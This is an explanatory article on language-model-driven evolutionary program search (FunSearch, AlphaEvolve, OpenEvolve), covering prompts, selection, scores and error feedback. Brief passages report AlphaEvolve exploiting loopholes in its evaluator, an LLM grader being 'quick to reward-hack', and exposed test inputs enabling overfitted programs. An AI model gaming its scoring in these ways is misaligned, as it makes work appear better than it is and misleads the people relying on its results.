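# What flows back to the language model in LLM-driven evolutionary program search

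## How does evolutionary program search with a language model work?

Evolutionary program search with a language model finds computer programs that do well on a task a machine can score. The model writes candidate programs, separate code runs and scores each one, and the better candidates go into the prompts the model uses to write new ones. The method suits problems where answers are easy to check but good ones are hard to find. It descends from genetic programming, which evolved programs through random changes and recombination but required researchers to design the permitted changes by hand for each kind of problem. A language model has learned common patterns from human-written code, so its changes tend to be sensible.

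The three systems most relevant here are FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced FunSearch in December 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch evolves a single short Python function at a time. One such function produced a larger cap set (a set of points in a grid, no three of them on a line) in eight dimensions than anyone had found before. Google DeepMind announced FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the new system edits whole files of code in any language and needs thousands of samples from a strong model, whereas FunSearch needed millions from a small one. Google Cloud's customer documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, labels FunSearch "legacy". *OpenEvolve* (2025),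 an open-source implementation of the AlphaEvolve design, appeared six days after the AlphaEvolve announcement. *CVEvolve* (2026), a paper on a related system, credits OpenEvolve to Asankhaya Sharma.

### The cycle

A user supplies an initial program, which can be trivial, and an evaluator. The evaluator is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numerical scores, also called fitness values. The system then repeats five steps.

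1. **Sample.** It picks earlier programs from the program database, the store of programs evaluated so far, with a preference for high scorers. In AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve one of these is the parent program, the one to improve, and the others serve as examples.
2. **Build a prompt.** It puts those programs into a text that asks for a better one.
3. **Generate.** The generator, which is the language model, answers with a new program, or with a list of edits that the system applies to the parent.
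4. **Evaluate.** The evaluator runs the new program on test inputs and scores it.
5. **Store.** The program and its score go into the database, where the next round of sampling can find them. FunSearch throws away programs that crash, run out of time or memory, or give invalid output.

Novikov and colleagues write this loop as six lines of pseudocode. In practice the steps overlap. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 processes that called the model alongside 150 that scored programs, so a prompt reflects whatever the database held at that moment.

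A search that always builds on its current best program can get stuck, because every small change to that program may make it worse. FunSearch therefore splits the database into islands, which are populations of programs that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen remaining island. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve combine islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short program and the best long one.

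### Two rounds of an invented search

Suppose the task is to pack items into bins that each hold 10 units. Items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed before the next appears. The program to evolve is the rule that chooses a bin for each item. The evaluator runs the rule on two sequences of item sizes, (5, 7, 3, 5) and (6, 5, 3, 4, 2), and the score is minus the total number of bins used. Each sequence adds up to 20, so no rule can use fewer than two bins on either.

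The user starts the search with "first fit", a standard rule that puts each item into the first bin with enough space. First fit scores −6.

In round one, the system samples first fit, the only program in the database, and asks the generator for a better one. Suppose the generator returns two candidates. The first omits the check that an item fits and puts the 7 into a bin with 5 units left, so the evaluator marks the packing invalid and the program is not added to the database. The second is "best fit", which puts each item into the bin with the least remaining space that still has room for it. On the first sequence, it puts the 3 exactly into the space left by the 7, which leaves room in the first bin for the last 5. Best fit scores −5 and enters the database.

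In round two the system samples best fit as the parent and shows first fit beside it. The generator returns a new rule that picks a bin the item would fill exactly, if there is one, and otherwise picks the open bin with the most space. This rule does better on the second sequence. After the 6 and the 5, the open spaces are 4 and 5. Best fit puts the 3 into the space of 4 and leaves a gap of 1 that no item can fill. The new rule puts it into the space of 5, which leaves spaces of 4 and 2 that match the last two items.

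| Rule | Bins for 5, 7, 3, 5 | Bins for 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fit (initial program) | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Best fit (round one) | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| Exact fit, else most space (round two) | 2 | 2 | −4 |

The example is simplified, but its change to the rule is close to one that FunSearch found. Romera-Paredes and colleagues started their search from best fit, and several of the evolved rules used a bin with little room only when the fit was very tight, leaving more space open otherwise. On a simulated test of 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* attributes the gain on another set of tests to the gaps that best fit can leave. The smallest item in those tests has size 20, so gaps of 18 or 19 stay empty.

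The prompt in round two contained a program that the generator had written in round one, included because the evaluator had accepted it. The return path is everything that passes in this way from the evaluator and the database into later prompts. The amount of information returned differs a good deal between the three systems. FunSearch returns only code, while the other two also return scores, program output and error messages.

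### What can change during a run

Talk of such a system "learning" or "improving" runs together three things that could change: the model's weights, its proposals, and the evaluator.

All three systems normally use a frozen model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same throughout the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch on Codey, a Google code model, with no further training on their problems. OpenEvolve sends its prompts to whichever model the user chooses, usually one that another company hosts. The model can also be trained while the search runs, as in a project that Novikov and colleagues cite. They describe training future base models on what AlphaEvolve achieves as a natural next step.

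When a language model's weights and sampling settings are fixed, the probability of each possible answer depends only on the prompt. Changing the prompt can change what the model proposes. For example, given one prompt that contains best fit and another that contains first fit, the tight-fit rule may be unlikely after one and fairly likely after the other. Anything a frozen model "learns" during a run must therefore be stored outside it, in the database and the prompts.

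The evaluator normally stays fixed too. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), who applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe it as deterministic code that the user typically provides. In their standard set-up, each evolved program is a search procedure, scored on how far it improves the best mathematical object found so far. Because that starting point changes, a program that would have scored well early in the run may score poorly later, even though the evaluator's code is the same. Any flaw in a fixed evaluator also remains open to exploitation for the whole run, and Georgiev and colleagues did see their system exploit such loopholes.

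### Two readings, and a test between them

People who build these systems describe them in two ways, often in the same paper.

On one reading, information flows only from the language model to the evaluator. The model proposes programs, most of them poor, and the evaluator keeps only those that work. Novikov and colleagues take this view when they credit automatic evaluation with allowing AlphaEvolve to "avoid any incorrect suggestions from the base LLM". Romera-Paredes and colleagues go further. They doubt that the model in FunSearch uses much context about the problem, and would rather see it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". If so, the system's reliability comes from the evaluator, and almost any model that writes competent code could be used.

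The other reading treats the system as a closed optimization loop, in which earlier results change what the model proposes next so that scores rise. This language is just as common. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) describe a "self-improving loop" in *FunSearch*, their announcement of that system. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve uses modern models' "ability to respond to feedback", and the *OpenEvolve* project page describes "a feedback loop" in which each generation learns from earlier mistakes.

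Both descriptions can be true of one run, since the same score is used to choose which programs the user may trust and which programs enter later prompts. Nobody disputes that the score filters programs, but there is disagreement over whether its effect on later prompts matters. An experiment can test this by replacing the returned material with a constant prompt, while keeping the model, the evaluator and the number of calls the same, and checking whether the distribution of proposals changes. The simplest version is seed-reset sampling, in which every proposal starts from the same initial program and nothing accumulates.

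When the prompt never changes, each proposal is an independent draw from the same distribution. If one draw reaches a target score with probability ε, then N draws reach it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1/1000, a thousand draws reach the target about 63% of the time. The best score so far therefore rises with more draws even when nothing is fed back to the model, so the rising best-score curves that reports on these systems tend to show are not evidence of a feedback loop.

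Some made-up odds for the packing example show how returning results to the model can help. Suppose a prompt containing first fit produces best fit once in 20 calls and the tight-fit rule once in 10,000, while a prompt containing best fit produces the tight-fit rule once in 50. A search that returns its results to the model then needs about 70 calls on average to reach the tight-fit rule, while seed-reset sampling, which always prompts with first fit, needs about 10,000. If the tight-fit rule instead came up once in 50 calls after either prompt, returning results would not help, and a one-way account, from model to search, would describe the whole run.

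The closed-loop reading requires the distribution of proposals to change, but that is probably not enough. Filling the prompt with earlier programs picked at random, regardless of score, would also change the proposals. The proposals must also shift toward higher scores, and the shift must depend on which programs came back. Testing this involves scoring the proposals from both conditions, comparing them, and checking whether the shift depends on the returned programs.

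Versions of this experiment exist for both Google systems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch with only the user's initial prompt, generated a large number of programs from it, and picked the best at the end. Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in a "No evolution" condition that repeatedly gave the model the same initial program. The AlphaEvolve control is looser because, as described, it keeps the program fixed but not necessarily the rest of the prompt. Both teams got worse results without the return path, but their plots show scores against the budget used and don't compare the proposals themselves, so the evidence that the distribution shifted is indirect.

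The cleanest comparison so far is in *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), for which Yang and Shi ran 1,750 searches on nine tasks, two in programming and seven in improving a written prompt. They separately varied whether each proposal edits the initial candidate or the best one so far, and what the model reads about the errors of the candidate it is editing. When every proposal edits the initial candidate and the model sees no feedback, not even a score, every prompt in a run is the same and the proposals are independent draws. The prompt also stays constant if it lists the initial candidate's first four failures, since those don't change. Yang and Shi can therefore distinguish a model that reads feedback once from a search that accumulates results, though the phrase "feedback loop" is used for both. On average, the accumulating searches ended well ahead. However, the runs were short, with at most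 8 evaluations for a prompt and 12 for a program, whereas the FunSearch comparison ran to about two and a half million programs.

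## What does FunSearch show the model about its earlier attempts?

FunSearch normally shows the model two earlier programs, with the better one second. The prompt contains no scores, error messages, or failed programs. The evaluator therefore influences the model only by affecting which programs appear in the prompt and in what order. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give pseudocode for the whole system in the supplement to their paper.

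### The prompt

To build a prompt, FunSearch picks one island at random, draws two programs from it and sorts them by score. The lower scorer becomes version 0 and the higher scorer version 1. FunSearch then adds the opening lines of version 2 and leaves the body for the model to write. The FunSearch paper calls this best-shot prompting, after few-shot prompting, in which a prompt includes a few worked examples.

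For the invented bin-packing task, a prompt containing first fit and best fit would look roughly like this. Here `space` lists the free space in each open bin that has room for the item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest priority.

```python
"""Packs items into as few bins as possible."""
import numpy as np

def priority_v0(item, space):
    """Rates each bin that could take the item."""
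    return -np.arange(len(space))

def priority_v1(item, space):
    """Improved version of `priority_v0`."""
    return -(space - item)

def priority_v2(item, space):
    """Improved version of `priority_v1`."""
```

The prompt is an unfinished Python file, which the model continues. Adding the line `return np.where(space == item, np.inf, space)` would give the winning rule from round two. FunSearch samples four answers to each prompt independently, so no answer can build on another. It adds the answers that receive a score to the island that supplied the prompt.

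The only words about quality in the prompt are "Improved version of", which FunSearch inserts automatically. They don't convey the size of the improvement, so a cap-set prompt would use the same words whether the two programs' sets had 200 and 512 points or 511 and 512. If the two programs tie, the words are wrong. The model also isn't told which test inputs went badly or how far the better program is from the record.

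The example prompt in the Nature paper leaves out the evaluator and the code that builds the solution. The model has to infer what earns a high score from the function's name, its arguments, a short description and the two earlier versions. Any comments the model wrote inside those versions also appear in the prompt, because they are part of the code.

### What happens to failures

The evaluator runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory (30 seconds and 2 GB for cap sets). A program enters the database only if it produces a score on at least one test input. The evaluator also rejects any program that calls an earlier version, an easy shortcut because the prompt includes earlier versions such as `priority_v1`.

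FunSearch tells the model nothing about rejected programs. If a particular mistake crashes a third of all samples, no later prompt mentions the crashes, so the model may keep making the mistake at much the same rate for the whole run. The model gets only indirect correction from the programs in its prompt, which all ran on at least one input. Code that imitates them is more likely to run too.

Programs that crash on some inputs and work on others stay in the database, with scores only for the inputs they handled. Their rank depends on how the system combines those scores, which the pseudocode does not define. Adding them up would be a bad choice for the packing task, because a rule that uses two bins on one sequence and crashes on the other would get −2, which beats the −4 of a perfect rule.

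### How the system chooses the two programs

FunSearch groups the programs on an island by their scores, and two programs share a group only if they score identically on every test input. It picks a group, then a program within it. A group's size does not affect its chance of being picked, so if the model has written best fit 900 times with different variable names, all 900 copies share one group's chance. If FunSearch drew programs directly, common rediscoveries would crowd out rarer ideas with similar scores.

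A group with score s_i has probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

This is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. T is a temperature: the lower it is, the more strongly the draw favors the best group. (It has nothing to do with the language model's own sampling temperature, which FunSearch keeps at 1.) T follows a cycle:

T = 0.1 × (1 − (n mod 30,000) / 30,000)

where n is the number of programs the island has stored. T starts at 0.1, falls steadily toward zero, and jumps back to 0.1 after 30,000 programs. With three groups that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the probabilities change as follows.

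| Group's score | Start of cycle, T = 0.1 | Halfway, T = 0.05 | After 27,000 programs, T = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 1.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.6 | 24.5% | 11.7% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 66.5% | 86.7% | more than 99.99% |

When two groups' scores differ by 0.1, the better group is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be sampled at the start of the cycle and e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely halfway through.

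The pseudocode puts raw scores into the formula without rescaling them, so the scale of the scores strongly affects which group is drawn. For cap sets, the score is the number of points in the set, so the smallest possible gap is 1. Even at the loosest setting, T = 0.1, that gap makes the better group e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. The best group is therefore drawn nearly every time, and the temperature cycle hardly matters on such a task. Dividing all scores by ten would cut the ratio at T = 0.1 from 22,000 to 2.7 and make the search much more exploratory.

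Best fit beats first fit by one bin in the packing example, so the same odds apply. The pseudocode does not specify whether both draws can pick the same group. If they can, the prompt printed above would appear at most about once in 11,000 tries. The model would almost always receive best fit twice, with the second copy labeled an improvement on the first. If the draws must differ, an island with only those two groups would produce that prompt every time. Either way, when scores are whole numbers, the prompt comes almost entirely from the top one or two groups on the island.

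Within a group, the system prefers shorter programs. The printed formula has a sign error and, as written, would favor longer ones, but the caption makes the intention clear. If the system measures each length relative to the longest program in the group, the preference is mild. A program half as long as the longest is about 1.6 times as likely to appear as the longest, and the ratio cannot exceed 2.7. All programs in a group have the same scores, so choosing a shorter one does not lower the test scores. Fawzi and Romera Paredes count compact programs among FunSearch's advantages because researchers can read and learn from them.

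### Islands and resets

FunSearch runs ten islands. Between resets, a discovery on one island doesn't affect the prompts the system builds from the other nine. Every four hours, a reset empties five islands and restarts each with one program from another island. The next prompt from a restarted island contains only that program and asks for version 1.

A reset also restarts the island's temperature cycle, because the count of stored programs starts over. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that generating two million samples takes two days on 15 graphics processors, which comes to about 17,000 samples per island between resets. Even if every sample ran, an island that lost its programs at every reset would get only a little over halfway through the 30,000-program cycle. Its temperature T would never fall below about 0.044, so only islands that survive a reset reach the lowest temperatures,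 where selection is strictest.

Resets help spread good programs, but they also narrow the search, because right after one, all ten islands descend from the five survivors. The prompt can narrow it further, since the model tends to write something close to what it has just read. Jordan Ellenberg, who also worked on the original FunSearch, rebuilt it with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues using the same prompt format, and they found signs of this narrowing (*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, 2025). They compared eight short runs with much longer single runs, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on three mathematical problems. The eight short runs together cost $4, and each long run cost $25.

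| Problem (higher is better) | Best of eight short runs | Long run, resets every 15 minutes | Long run, resets every hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap set in 8 dimensions | 379 | 370 | 349 |
| Narrow admissible tuples | 582 | 498 | 561 |
| Grid points with no isosceles triangle | 90 | 90 | 86 |

Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model may be too strongly influenced by its own previous choices, which keep appearing in the prompt. They describe the short runs as substantially better on all three problems, but the last row is a tie, and with only one long run per setting, luck could easily have affected the results. Still, using about six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) brought no improvement. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) reports a related result from using FunSearch to generate difficult inputs for packing rules. Starting from the best construction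 known to mathematicians gave a high initial score, but the search then stagnated quickly.

### The skeleton

FunSearch evolves a short function inside a skeleton, a fixed program that the user supplies. In the cap-set skeleton, the function takes a point and returns a numerical priority. Fixed code then builds the set greedily by adding the point with the highest priority, ruling out every point that would complete a line, and repeating until no points remain. The initial function returns 0 for every point.

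This arrangement focuses the search on the part of the program where new ideas matter, and the fixed code guarantees a valid cap set whatever the priorities are. In the packing example, a skeleton that offers only bins with enough room would have prevented the invalid packing in round one. The team got clearly worse results in tests without a skeleton.

The skeleton also limits what returns to the model to versions of one short function with the same arguments. The prompt leaves out the solution that the function produced, such as the 512 points of the record cap set, and any account of how the fixed code built it. Ellenberg and colleagues point out that a priority function is good or bad only in combination with a particular solver. The model may therefore have to improve a function without seeing the code that uses it.

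*FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of how much information this can leave out. It used FunSearch to sort the integers from 1 to some limit into five classes, so that no class contains two different numbers together with their sum. A fixed solver takes the integers in order. For each one, the evolved function ranks the classes, and the solver picks the highest-ranked class that stays valid. It never moves a number after placing it, and it stops when no class is valid.

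The best function reached 195. It could not place 196 because every class already held two numbers that add up to 196, such as 1 and 195 in one class and 3 and 193 in another. A programmer trying to improve the function would want to know that, but FunSearch gives the model only the code, which the system selected for its score of 195.

Vicenzi and colleagues then reached 207 with a SAT solver, which searches for a solution to a list of logical constraints and can undo earlier choices. They attribute the difference to their greedy solver and not to FunSearch in general. The comparison is uneven because the SAT search started with partial information from a 207-number solution that someone else had already found. A better priority function might have got further with the same greedy solver, and a log of the blocked placements might have helped the model write one, but nobody has tested that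 here.

Researchers can carry more information back to the search than the prompt does. While working on admissible sets, which are building blocks for large cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of the evolved functions and noticed that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three that looked interchangeable. Rotating the coordinates within a group left the priority unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to search only for sets with this symmetry, and the new search found larger sets, which improved the known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow.

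### The models since 2023

FunSearch's original models are now out of date. The default was Codey, from Google's PaLM 2 generation, and the team also tested StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. Both are good at continuing code, so asking for the next function in a file suits them. In a December 2024 update, Fawzi and Romera Paredes write that better general models had removed the need for a specialized one, and that they could now build on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Successors such as AlphaEvolve use frontier models, the most capable general models available. These can follow long instructions and interpret error messages, so there is more reason to include both in the prompt.

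With FunSearch's own sparse prompt, a stronger model does not reliably do better. Ellenberg and colleagues tried seven models and found little connection between price and results. GPT-4o, the most expensive, did best on average on the isosceles-triangle problem, came in the middle on cap sets and was among the worst on admissible tuples. *The Art of Being Difficult* compared GPT-4.1-mini with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral's open-mistral-nemo. It reports that larger models wrote better programs on average, but that smaller ones were good enough, and sometimes better, when only the best program counted. The models in both comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

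## What do AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve add to the next prompt?

Besides earlier programs and their scores, the next prompt in AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve can include program output, error messages and judgments from a second language model. How much of this it includes depends partly on the system and partly on the user, who writes the evaluator and chooses the settings.

### AlphaEvolve's example prompt

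Novikov and colleagues print one prompt, in abbreviated form, for a program that trains an image classifier. It contains, in this order:

1. an instruction to act as an expert software developer and keep improving the code
2. prior programs that did well, each with its scores above its code
3. the current program, which is the parent, with its own scores
4. rules for writing edits, with an example and a reminder that the edits must fit together
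5. a request for a new idea that draws on expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning

Only the programs and their scores depend on earlier results, and the rest of the prompt is fixed text. The example prompt contains one prior program and the current one.

| Program | `top_1_acc` | `neg_eval_log_loss` | `average_score` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.796 | 0.230 | 0.513 |
| Current | 0.862 | 0.387 | 0.624 |

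The accuracy score is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly, and the average is the mean of the other two numbers. A FunSearch prompt would have described the current program only as an improved version. This prompt also shows that its accuracy is 6.6 percentage points higher.

The published part of the prompt contains no explanation of the labels. The name `neg_eval_log_loss` suggests a loss with its sign flipped, since AlphaEvolve treats higher scores as better. But a classifier's log loss is never negative, so flipping its sign can't give 0.387. Novikov and colleagues probably made up the numbers for the example. If a real prompt contained them, the model would have to guess whether 0.387 was better or worse than 0.230.

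The generator's answer in the same example gives a short argument and then lists its edits. It increases the network's main blocks from three to six and replaces the training method, Adam, with AdamW, a variant that also keeps the network's weights small. The argument relies on the code more than on the scores. It justifies the extra blocks by saying that three are few, and the smaller weights as a way to prevent overfitting, which means doing well on training data and worse on new data. The scores can't show whether the classifier was overfitting, because the prompt doesn't include its accuracy on the training data. If the evaluator had also returned that number, the generator would have had some evidence for choosing between the two changes.

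The AlphaEvolve paper doesn't say whether later prompts include the model's argument for its edits, or how many prior programs a prompt usually contains. It describes the rule for choosing those programs in one sentence, as inspired by MAP-Elites and island models. Only Google can therefore estimate how likely a given program is to reappear in a prompt, whereas anyone can do so for FunSearch from its published formula.

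### Program output

Users can add more to this basic prompt. The most relevant addition here is rendered evaluation results, as Novikov and colleagues call them, which usually means a program, the result of running it, and its scores. For the invented packing task, the material returned with best fit might look like this.

```
score: -5
sequence 1 (5, 7, 3, 5):     bins [5, 5] [7, 3]
sequence 2 (6, 5, 3, 4, 2):  bins [6, 3] [5, 4] [2]
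```

The score alone doesn't show which sequence went badly. The output shows that the first two bins of sequence 2 each stopped at 9 and that the last item needed its own bin, which points to the mistake that the round-two rule avoids. The output also reveals the test inputs, which the model could use to write a rule that works only on these two sequences.

AlphaEvolve's other options add text that doesn't come from earlier results. Users can supply equations, code or whole papers, and they can give alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, from which the system picks at random. The random wording means that two prompts can differ even when the database hasn't changed. (The system can also have a model write and improve some of the instructions during the run.)

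A user's instructions can give the model information it could otherwise infer from failed checks. In AlphaEvolve's search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the evaluator rounded every number in a proposed solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, to rule out numerical error. A solution full of in-between numbers would probably have failed the check, so Novikov and colleagues asked for near-whole numbers in the prompt, in plain English. The best-known program from that search includes a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values, along with many other changes built up over 15 rounds of edits.

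### Scores from a second model

Some qualities, such as how simple a program is, are hard to measure with code, so AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade them in a separate call. It includes the grade among the program's other scores or uses it to discard programs that don't meet some standard. Novikov and colleagues call this "LLM-generated feedback", but as they describe it, only a number comes back, without the grader's reasons.

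A grade of this kind can appear above the program like any other score, and it also influences which programs the system samples. However, the grader may give the same program different grades at different times, or reward a program that only looks simple. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* now advises customers against grading directly with a language model because it is slow, noisy and "quick to reward-hack", meaning that the search soon finds ways to raise the grade without doing the task better. It recommends instead having an expert compare pairs of outputs, fitting a simple statistical model to the expert's choices, and using that fixed model as the score.

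### Several metrics at once

The matrix experiments also show why a single score can be too coarse. The aim was to find a method that uses as few multiplications as possible. That count is a whole number and seldom improves, so the evaluator also reported how often a program reached its best count from different random starting points. If two programs both get down to 49 multiplications, one from 2 starts in 20 and the other from 12, the second is the better one to build on, and the extra score separates them.

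Novikov and colleagues report that adding metrics often improves results even on the one metric the user cares about. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different metrics tend to work in different ways, so the prompt contains a wider range of examples. If so, the extra metrics help mainly by changing which programs are included in the prompt, and less through the scores printed there.

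Google's cloud version of AlphaEvolve keeps the best program for each metric. It also tracks the Pareto frontier, which excludes any program that another program beats on at least one metric and at least matches on the rest. In the packing task, a rule that scores −5 and runs in one millisecond and a rule that scores −4 and runs in forty milliseconds could both be on the frontier, so either might be chosen as the next parent. Google Cloud recommends three to five metrics, because with many more, nearly every program is ahead on at least one and the search loses direction.

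### Returning the best solution as well as the code

When AlphaEvolve evolves search procedures for mathematical problems, it passes on solutions as well as programs. Each new program starts from the best construction so far, such as an arrangement of circles, and has a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds. According to Novikov and colleagues, early programs tended to make large gains from simple or random starting points, while later ones specialized in fine adjustments to constructions already close to optimal.

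The new program receives the construction as input data, so the construction doesn't have to pass through the language model. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the prompt includes it too. Results can therefore build on each other during a run even if the model learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose a model ignored its prompt and always wrote the same program, which slightly improves any construction in 1,000 seconds. Running fifty copies in sequence would still give a better result than running one, because each copy would start from the previous copy's result.

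A control experiment that uses seed-reset sampling in the strict sense would therefore have to reset both the program and the best construction in this set-up. If every proposal starts from the initial program but the best construction carries over, the run can still accumulate results.

A series of programs often produces the final construction. Rerunning only the last program from a random start may not reproduce it, because that program may be good only at refining an existing construction.

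### What a cloud customer can send back

Google made AlphaEvolve available to its cloud customers in July 2026 (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026). Google supplies the language models, the program database and the component that builds the prompts, while the customer writes the evaluator (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*). The evaluator runs on the customer's own machines or on rented servers, so the customer decides what information about each program the service receives. InfoQ presents this as an advantage for companies with code they can't share. They can keep the evaluator and its test data private, but they still have to share the program they want to improve. Google's tutorial uploads it in the first step of a run.

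For each program, the customer's evaluator can return two kinds of material, which Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* defines.

- Scores are named numbers, and higher is always better. A customer who wants to cut running time sends the time with a minus sign.
- Insights are short texts with a label, ideally no more than ten per program. Google's examples include a note that a program passed all five of its tests, and a warning that it ran 3% slower on a large dataset.

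Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve service automatically adds customers' text insights to later prompts, according to *Context and prompt configuration*. Google advises customers to make the insights specific and brief, and gives "evaluation failed" as an example of a poor one. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends sending the insights with one overall score for the search to maximize and the separate scores and penalties behind it.

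Other settings limit what the model can read. By default, the prompt leaves out the code that the model may not change, much as FunSearch's published example leaves out the skeleton. Google Cloud recommends including the full program for problems that need complex reasoning about its structure. It also recommends keeping the material in the prompt below 200,000 tokens, because the model's edits get worse beyond that. A long log from one program could therefore take space from other programs or from the user's explanation of the problem.

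Google's safety filters can also block a prompt when a raw error log contains alarming phrases, and the customer's machine may then wait indefinitely for a new program. Google therefore tells customers to shorten and filter their logs.

In the 2025 paper by Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve generated programs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. For experiments created since October 26, 2026, the cloud service uses Gemini 4 Argon unless the customer picks another model.

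### OpenEvolve's prompt

OpenEvolve is open source, so its prompts are much easier to inspect than AlphaEvolve's, though they change between releases. The current documentation covers version 0.4.0, released on September 28, 2026. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompt template from its own experiments, which may differ in detail from the one in 0.4.0.

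Each call to the model includes a system message, which the user writes in advance, and a second message that OpenEvolve assembles from its database. For the packing task, the second message would look roughly like this.

```
# Current Program Information
- Fitness: -5
- Feature coordinates: complexity 2, diversity 4
- Focus areas: improve the fitness score

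## Previous Execution Feedback
sequence 2: bins [6, 3] [5, 4] [2]

# Program Evolution History
(first fit, with its score, and other earlier programs)

# Current Program
(the code of best fit)

# Task
Rewrite the program to improve its fitness score.
```

*Fitness* is the main score. *Feature coordinates* give the program's place in the MAP-Elites grid, where each cell stands for one kind of program. OpenEvolve can sort programs by code length and by how much their structure differs from that of other programs, and users can add their own measurements, such as memory use. The documentation has an example with 10 levels of length, 20 of performance and 15 of memory use, which makes 3,000 cells. OpenEvolve also tells the model in the prompt that solutions with similar fitness but different features are valuable, which gives it a reason to write something unusual even if that doesn't raise the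 score. But the template lists only the current program's coordinates, so the model can't tell which cells are still empty.

*Focus areas* are short suggestions about what to improve. The *evolution history* holds earlier programs. Xing and colleagues set it to include three of the best programs and two chosen for diversity, the same numbers as in an example configuration for version 0.4.0. User-written templates for OpenEvolve also list previous attempts, with separate lines for the change, the resulting performance and the outcome. This list can show the model which ideas have already failed, which neither FunSearch nor AlphaEvolve's published example does. CodeEvolve, another open system that Xing and colleagues tested, presents the current program's ancestors as earlier messages in a conversation.

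The system message doesn't change with the results, but it can contain much of what FunSearch leaves out. One of the project's test tasks is to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. In the version that Xing and colleagues used, the message includes geometric hints and AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635 as the figure to match. The fitness score is the program's total divided by that figure, so the model can tell from a score of 0.82 that the program is 18% short of the target.

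Results also reach the prompt more slowly through users, who revise the system message after watching a run. Asankhaya Sharma did this in the circle-packing run that he published when he launched *OpenEvolve*. The search had reached about 2.32 by generation 100. To get past a plateau, Sharma started a second phase in which he changed several settings and rewrote the message to suggest optimization techniques. With that guidance, the model wrote the final program, which calls a standard numerical optimizer and reached 2.634. The current documentation recommends that all users do the same by running 20 to 50 iterations, noting where the search gets stuck, and adding guidance.

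### Artifacts

In OpenEvolve, the text that an evaluator returns alongside its scores is called "artifacts". Artifacts can include error output, timing data, compiler warnings, or a second model's comments on the code. The 2025 launch announcement described prompts made of past programs, their scores and problem descriptions, and did not mention artifacts. They are a headline feature in version 0.4.0.

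In one example in the documentation, an evaluator returns scores for performance and correctness, along with four artifacts: a warning about inefficient memory access, timing data, a model's comment that the variable names could be better, and a build warning about an unused variable. The next prompt includes the two warnings and the comment under the heading "Previous Execution Feedback". The timing data doesn't appear in the example prompt, and the documentation gives no reason.

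OpenEvolve calls this a "side-channel", though it is deliberate, unlike a side channel in computer security, which is an unintended leak. Scores determine which programs survive and which the system samples. Artifacts go straight into the prompt and don't count toward a program's fitness. A user can therefore test what the text contributes by switching artifacts off without changing the selection rules.

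Dria's *Towards Open Evolutionary Agents* reports a test of this kind with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AlgoTune, a benchmark that asks for faster versions of existing numerical programs. OpenEvolve reached an average speedup of 1.29 times with artifacts and 1.07 times without them. In the same series of tests, raising the model's sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 had a slightly larger effect, cutting the speedup from 1.29 to 1.02.

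### Whose errors come back?

An error message can help only if it reaches a later prompt, and it is not entirely clear when that happens in either system. The evaluator's text is attached to the program it evaluated. If that program scores badly, the search is unlikely to choose it again, so its error message may never appear in a later prompt.

Google's guidance is inconsistent about whether explanations of failures go back to Gemini. In Google's tutorial, a program whose circles overlap gets a score of minus infinity and an insight that explains the problem, and the insight goes to Gemini so that the next programs avoid the same mistake. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* says that AlphaEvolve ignores programs that fail basic checks, such as code that doesn't compile, and that their error logs are useful only to people who study the run afterwards.

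The difference may depend on the kind of failure, since a program that produces overlapping circles has run, unlike one with broken syntax. Or the service may collect insights separately from the programs they describe, so that a message can return without its program. Google hasn't published enough to determine the reason. The safest course for customers is to give partial credit, as Google Cloud recommends for partial failures. A program that passes four out of five tests should score 0.8, so that it and its messages remain candidates for later prompts.

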